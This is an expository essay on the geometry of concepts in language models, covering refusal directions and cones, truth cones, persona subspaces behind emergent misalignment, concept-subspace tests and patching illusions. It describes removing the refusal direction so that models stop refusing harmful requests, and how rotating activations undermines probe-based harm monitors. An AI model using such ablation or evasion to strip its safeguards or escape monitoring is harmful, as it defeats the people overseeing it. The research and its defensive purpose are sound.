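For a yes-or-no concept such as harm, a linear probe uses only one direction, even if the concept takes up several dimensions. Suppose the k rows of a matrix B span the concept's subspace, and a probe weights the coordinates Bx of a representation x by a vector a. Its score is a·(Bx) = (Bᵀa)·x, which is an ordinary probe's score along the single direction Bᵀa. A linear readout from the subspace therefore can't do better than one from the best single direction. The extra dimensions can matter for concepts with more than two values, for non-linear readouts,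 for steering, and for removing a concept.

### The evidence for one direction

Arditi and colleagues supported the single-direction view in 2024 with two interventions. Adding the refusal direction made chat models refuse harmless requests, as in the yoga example. Removing it made them much less likely to refuse harmful ones. Removal replaces each activation x with x − (v·x)v, where v is the unit vector along the refusal direction. The first result is evidence that the direction is enough to cause refusal, and the second is evidence that refusal normally depends on it.

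Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, turned this pair of interventions into a general test. They added or removed k directions at once, and called a behaviour t-dimensional if control improved until k reached t and then levelled off. They tried 1, 2, 3 and 5 directions in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, and counted only coherent responses as successes. Refusal of harmful requests was one-dimensional by this test, because extra directions did little to improve either intervention.

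Wang and colleagues computed the directions from differences between activations for harmful and harmless requests. They used the centres of clusters of differences, singular vectors, and principal components. All three methods worked in Qwen, but only the cluster centres and singular vectors worked well in Llama. Principal components may have done worse there because principal component analysis subtracts the average difference, which is the difference-of-means direction, before computing the components.

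The results were different when Wang and colleagues instructed the models to refuse every request, including harmless ones. Removing five directions had little effect on these refusals in Llama and made Qwen's responses incoherent. Wang and colleagues conclude that refusal in general has a richer geometry than refusal of harmful requests. But they computed the directions at the last token of finished responses, so the directions may reflect that the model has refused rather than what makes it refuse. They also removed them only in the middle third of the layers, and later layers could still be influenced by the instruction in the prompt.

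*Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens* (2026) reports a similar result for another concept, whether a noun is used literally or figuratively. In the later layers of several models, one direction separated the two uses, and adding dimensions weakened the separation. A well-fitted probe could ignore unhelpful dimensions, so this doesn't show that the other dimensions hold no information about the concept.

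### Refusal cones

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) make the main case for more than one direction. They used gradient descent to search for directions that cause refusal when added, and that prevent it when removed while barely changing answers to harmless requests. The last condition reduced side effects. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the difference-of-means direction lowered the TruthfulQA score from 55.8 to 47.8, while removing the optimised direction lowered it only to 51.4.

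They then searched for cones in which every direction meets these conditions, and tested each cone by sampling 256 directions from it. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. As the number of dimensions grew, the weakest directions in a cone became less effective, especially in smaller models.

The basis vectors of a cone are perpendicular, but perpendicular directions can still interact across layers, although researchers often treat them as independent. Within one layer, removing v from an activation x leaves the component along a perpendicular direction r unchanged, because r·(x − (v·x)v) = r·x. A later layer can mix the two. Suppose the next layer adds the first coordinate to the second, so (a, b) becomes (a, a + b). The activation (2, 1) then becomes (2, 3). If we remove the first coordinate before that layer, (2, 1) becomes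 (0, 1), which the layer leaves unchanged, so the second coordinate ends up at 1 instead of 3.

Wollschläger and colleagues found the same effect in real models. They optimised a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-of-means direction, and removing either one changed how strongly the other was present in later layers. They therefore propose a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing either one leaves the cosine between the activations and the other direction unchanged at every layer.

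Wollschläger and colleagues penalised changes in these cosines during the search and found several refusal directions that were nearly independent of the difference of means and of one another. Each new direction generally had less effect than the one before, but all had much more effect than random vectors. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more together had a larger effect than removing the difference of means. Removing difference-of-means directions from several layers together gave no such increase. They conclude that several independent mechanisms produce refusal.

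### How one sensitive direction can produce a cone

Like the perpendicular coding vectors, a cone of working directions could arise from a single sensitive direction g. Choose five perpendicular unit vectors that each have a cosine of 1/√5, or 0.45, with g. A unit vector in their cone has non-negative coefficients whose squares add up to 1, so the coefficients themselves add up to at least 1. Its cosine with g is therefore

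(λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + λ₄ + λ₅)/√5 ≥ 0.45.

For small changes, every direction in this five-dimensional cone has at least 45% of g's effect, even though the later layers respond only to g. In a k-dimensional cone, the minimum is 1/√k of g's effect, and the basis vectors at the cone's edges have this minimum effect. This would explain why the weakest directions get worse in cones with more dimensions, and why Wollschläger and colleagues found that the basis vectors tend to fail first.

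Removing a direction can also affect the output because the direction has a component along another one that the later layers respond to. Removing a unit vector b from an activation x is the same as adding the steering vector −(b·x)b. Suppose the later layers respond only to the first coordinate, x is (2, 3), and b is (1, 2)/√5, which has a cosine of 0.45 with the first axis. Removing b leaves (0.4, −0.2), so the first coordinate falls from 2 to 0.4.

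Representational independence doesn't rule this out either. It means that removing one direction doesn't change how strongly the other is present, but both could still contribute to the same later decision. Removing both would then have a larger effect than removing one, a result that Wollschläger and colleagues attribute to separate mechanisms.

Repeating the search from different random starting points would help to decide whether refusal takes up five dimensions or one. If it takes up five, different searches should find cones that span similar subspaces, with five small principal angles between them. If the later layers respond to a single direction, the subspaces need to share only that direction, so one angle would be near 0 and the other four could be near 90 degrees. A low cosine between two working directions is much weaker evidence that refusal takes up several dimensions because,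 as *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering* (2026) points out, directions chosen separately in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular by default.

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, traced part of such a shared effect. When Qwen3-1.7B can't answer a factual question, it either refuses by saying so or makes up an answer. Kazei found three directions, 50 to 81 degrees apart, that push it towards refusing: one from a probe, one from the decoder vector of a dictionary feature, and one from direct optimisation. When Kazei added each direction after the last layer, where only the final normalisation and the output matrix follow, it raised the scores of words that begin refusals, mainly the "As" of "As of my knowledge cutoff".

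The table shows the share of questions with made-up answers where the model's first word changed to one that usually begins a refusal. The columns give the length of the added vector as a percentage of the activation's typical length.

| Direction | 12% | 30% | 91% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 22% | 35% | 92% |
| Dictionary feature | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Direct optimisation | 54% | 100% | 100% |

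The probe direction has a cosine of 0.25 with the feature's vector. If it worked only through its component along that vector, it would need to be about four times as long as that vector to have the same effect. It needed only about twice the length, so the rest of the probe direction also contributes, partly by promoting other openings such as "There". The three directions have largely the same effect, but that effect doesn't come from a single shared vector alone.

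Changing the first word often did not produce a refusal. About 30% of responses were refusals for each direction Kazei used at an effective strength. Forcing the model to begin with "As", without changing its activations, produced refusals in 37% of responses.

The number of dimensions also depends on what counts as the behaviour. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* reports that both of its kinds of refusal direction generally increase refusals, but that one leads the model to cite a lack of knowledge and the other to cite safety. The 11 directions that Joad and colleagues studied showed a similar pattern. One dimension may be enough to control whether a model refuses, but not what reason it gives.

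### Cones for factual truth

*From Directions to Cones* (2025) applied the cone method to a model that had to answer "Yes" or "No" to factual statements such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris". Yu, Bulusu and colleagues searched for directions that, when added, turn "No" into "Yes" for false statements and, when removed, turn "Yes" into "No" for true ones. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that switched when they removed directions from cones of one to five dimensions.

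| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |

Yu and colleagues say that more dimensions generally improve control, but a single direction already switched at least 98.6% of answers in every model. The table does show many other directions that work nearly as well in the three larger models.

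It is less clear that these directions represent truth. A direction that only makes the model more likely to say "Yes" would pass both tests. Yu and colleagues got similar results with the answers "true" and "false", but a general tendency to affirm would explain those too. Asking the model whether it is wrong to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris would separate the two explanations, because the truthful answer is "No".

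They also report that only the first basis vector of each cone has any similarity to the difference-of-means direction, with a cosine of 0.12 to 0.23 in Gemma-2-9B. The other basis vectors had cosines of around 0.000000001. Two random directions in that model's 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.017, so values this close to 0 almost certainly come from a step in the method that made the vectors perpendicular. These values aren't evidence that the difference of means captures only one part of how the model represents truth.

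Yu and colleagues found no useful cone for sentiment or toxicity. For toxicity, they couldn't find even one direction that worked well enough to start the search. So these failures don't show that either concept has only one dimension.

### Days of the week

A circular arrangement gives a clearer reason to use more than one direction. If a model places the seven weekdays evenly around a circle, neighbouring days are 51.4 degrees apart. Two probes can recover the day, as with the months, but steering along a straight line in the plane of the circle can fail.

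Monday and Thursday are 154 degrees apart on the circle of days, so an activation halfway along the straight line between them is only 22% as far from the centre as either day. Most points in the plane don't correspond to any day, so a subspace that contains the whole circle doesn't fully describe the concept.

There is also no single steering vector for "one day later". The step from Monday to Tuesday has a cosine of −0.90 with the step from Thursday to Friday, so adding the Monday step to Thursday's activation would move it in nearly the opposite direction from Friday. Rotating the activation by 51.4 degrees within the plane moves it one day later.

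*MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for concepts with several values, describes a 2025 method that steers by replacing one day's angle with another's and then rebuilding the activation, which changes the model's predictions about weekdays. The benchmark also scores whether steering can reach the whole range of a concept's values. A vector that always produces Friday may look like a success if a test only checks whether the output mentions a weekday.

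### The persona subspace behind emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. This is called emergent misalignment. Nadaf tested whether emergent misalignment depends on the persona subspace described earlier, which came from the model before this fine-tuning.

Without intervention, 27.7% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned. When Nadaf removed the persona subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning, the rate was 0.0%. Removing a random subspace of the same dimension left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona subspace's contribution to the original model, before any fine-tuning, raised the rate from 0% to 45.4% at the highest strength in the planned range. Adding a random vector of the same length caused no misalignment.

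Removing the subspace only after fine-tuning had a smaller effect, eliminating about 36% of the misalignment. So the subspace was necessary for the misalignment to develop under this training, but other parts of the activations could sustain much of it afterwards.

Nadaf acknowledges a weakness in the random control, which matched the number of dimensions removed but not how much of the activations they carry. A random subspace with a few of the model's 5,120 dimensions probably carries very little, so removing it disturbs the model much less. A stronger control would remove a subspace that is unrelated to personas but carries the same share of the activations. Nadaf did rule out the possibility that the result came from the persona subspace's overlap with a direction for the model's usual assistant character, since excluding that direction from the removal didn't change the result.

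The fine-tuned model also stopped giving the narrow bad advice it had been trained to give, and its score for this fell from 0.902 to 0. Nadaf used the same alignment ratings for both outcomes, so any intervention that improved alignment everywhere would have lowered this score. The intervention may therefore have removed the model's ability to play a bad character rather than something specific to misalignment.

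These tests show that this subspace matters, but not how many of its dimensions are necessary, because Nadaf compares it with random subspaces rather than with single directions inside it. Some of the evidence suggests that one direction dominates. Fine-tuning three models on bad medical, financial and sports advice moved their activations in nearly the same direction, with a similarity score of 0.90 compared with 0.11 for random changes. Nadaf also cites studies in which a single persona-like feature increased or reduced the behaviour.

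### Testing what a subspace contains

A good concept subspace should contain the concept and leave out others. Naowarat and colleagues measure this with four quantities:

- Retention is a new probe's accuracy on the concept inside the subspace, and should be high.
- Leakage is a new probe's accuracy on the concept in what remains after removing the subspace, and should be low.
- Purity is the error rate for a different concept inside the subspace, and should be high.
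- Interference is the error rate for that other concept after removing the subspace, and should be low.

They use one part of the data to find the subspace, another to train the probes and a third to test them. The table gives retention and leakage in BERT for gender (two classes) and profession (28 classes). The last row gives the ideal values, which are the accuracy on the full activations for retention and the accuracy of always guessing the most common class for leakage.

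| How they found the subspace | Gender retention | Gender leakage | Profession retention | Profession leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 60.3% | 99.1% | 53.4% | 74.3% |
| Classifier weights | 99.3% | 98.7% | 77.7% | 63.8% |
| Covariance with the labels | 99.1% | 58.6% | 72.0% | 30.0% |
| LEACE | 99.3% | 58.6% | 76.0% | 30.0% |
| Ideal | 99.1% | 53.5% | 74.7% | 30.0% |

After the classifier's gender direction was removed, a new probe could still identify gender with 98.7% accuracy. The covariance method also removes just one direction for gender, but accuracy then falls to 58.6%, close to guessing. The high accuracy in the first case therefore doesn't show that gender takes up many dimensions.

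For a two-class concept such as gender, the covariance between activations and labels points along the difference between the class means. Removing that direction gives both classes the same mean in the data used to find it, which leaves a linear probe almost no information to use. A classifier's weights can point in a very different direction, and removing that direction instead leaves most of the difference between the means. So when a linear probe can still predict gender well after a removal (high leakage), the cause may be a poor choice of direction rather than a concept with many dimensions. Non-linear probes might still find gender after either removal.

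Retention alone is a weak test because random subspaces can also score well. In a BERT model fine-tuned to recognise professions, random subspaces of at most 28 dimensions retained profession with 84.1% accuracy, the same as the full 768 dimensions. Comparing a subspace with a random one of the same size shows how much of the retention comes from size alone.

Larger subspaces contain more of a concept, but they also pick up other concepts. Naowarat and colleagues showed this with HuBERT, a speech model, in which larger subspaces for speaker identity also picked up the speech sound being spoken. They used LEACE to find the subspaces from 1,172 speakers and tested them on 40 others.

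| Dimensions | Speaker accuracy inside | Speaker accuracy outside | Sound errors inside | Sound errors outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60.9% | 39.7% | 89.0% | 12.4% |
| 100 | 70.2% | 23.8% | 83.9% | 12.6% |
| 300 | 75.6% | 11.3% | 60.5% | 14.0% |
| 500 | 77.4% | 6.9% | 30.2% | 17.1% |
| 700 | 79.0% | 3.7% | 13.9% | 36.6% |
| 768 (all) | 80.0% | 2.7% | 12.2% | 92.1% |

The full space contains all the speaker information, but it is useless as a speaker subspace because it also contains everything else. The table shows no obvious point between the extremes at which the speaker subspace is complete. At 300 dimensions, the subspace contains most of the speaker information but also a good deal of information about sounds. Anyone who states the dimension of such a concept therefore has to state how much leakage and impurity they accept.

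Removing one concept can also affect a second more than removing the second affects the first. In BERT, removing the LEACE subspace for gender raised profession errors only from 25.3% to 26.5%, while removing the profession subspace raised gender errors from 0.9% to 15.1%. As with the refusal planes, principal angles can't show this asymmetry.

Fresh data are important for these tests because LEACE's guarantee that no linear probe can recover the concept covers only the data used to find the subspace. On new speech data, a probe still identified sounds with 29.6% accuracy after LEACE was applied, compared with 7.8% for guessing.

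### When patching a subspace misleads

Grant's swaps and the transfer of sums by Feucht and colleagues are both examples of patching, which replaces the part of an activation that lies in a subspace to see whether the output changes.

Makelov and colleagues showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that patching can create an illusion. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first encodes whether a city is in France, but no later layer uses it. The second affects the output but is 0 for every real input. A French city gives (1, 0) and an Italian one gives (−1, 0), so swapping their whole activations doesn't change the output.

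We now patch only the direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The difference between the two activations is (2, 0), and its component along v is (1, 1). Adding this to the Italian city's activation gives (0, 1). The second coordinate is now 1, so the output changes. This happens because the patch turns information that the model ignores into a signal that never occurs naturally, but it can be mistaken for evidence that the model uses v to represent France. Makelov and colleagues show that the same can happen with subspaces of more than one dimension.

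In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition, so the proposed check can reject sound explanations. They also argue that the illusions found in practice come from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces.

A direct check is to split v into the part that affects later layers and the part that doesn't, and patch each separately. If the part that affects later layers doesn't vary with the concept on ordinary inputs, a successful patch of v is poor evidence about how the model normally works.

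Random subspaces of equal dimension are a weaker control for patching than for retention, because a search can find an unused pathway that a random subspace would almost certainly miss. Repeating the search with shuffled labels and testing the result on new prompts would show how often the search succeeds without a real concept to find.

### Which conflicts a subspace view removes

Treating a concept as a subspace removes conflicts that arise when researchers pick different directions from the same subspace, as with the January and April probes. It doesn't resolve conflicts caused by redundancy, such as BERT's two subspaces for profession. In that case, measuring retention in each subspace is a better test than comparing their angles.

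Rotating the whole activation space is still a problem because it also moves the subspace. After a random rotation in D dimensions, a fixed k-dimensional subspace contains on average k/D of a concept direction's squared length. For eight dimensions out of 5,120, that is 0.16%. A monitor would need to keep 2,560 dimensions to retain half of the squared length on average, so widening the subspace is no substitute for estimating the rotation and undoing it.

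Principal angles also can't detect harmful changes that preserve the subspace, such as a 90-degree rotation within the harm plane or a constant shift.

Knowing the subspace makes some repairs easier. If an update rotates the harm direction within a known five-dimensional subspace, the monitor's owner can fit a new probe with five weights instead of thousands, which should require far fewer labelled requests. The owner would still have to check that harm can be read from that subspace in the new model, and then set a new threshold.
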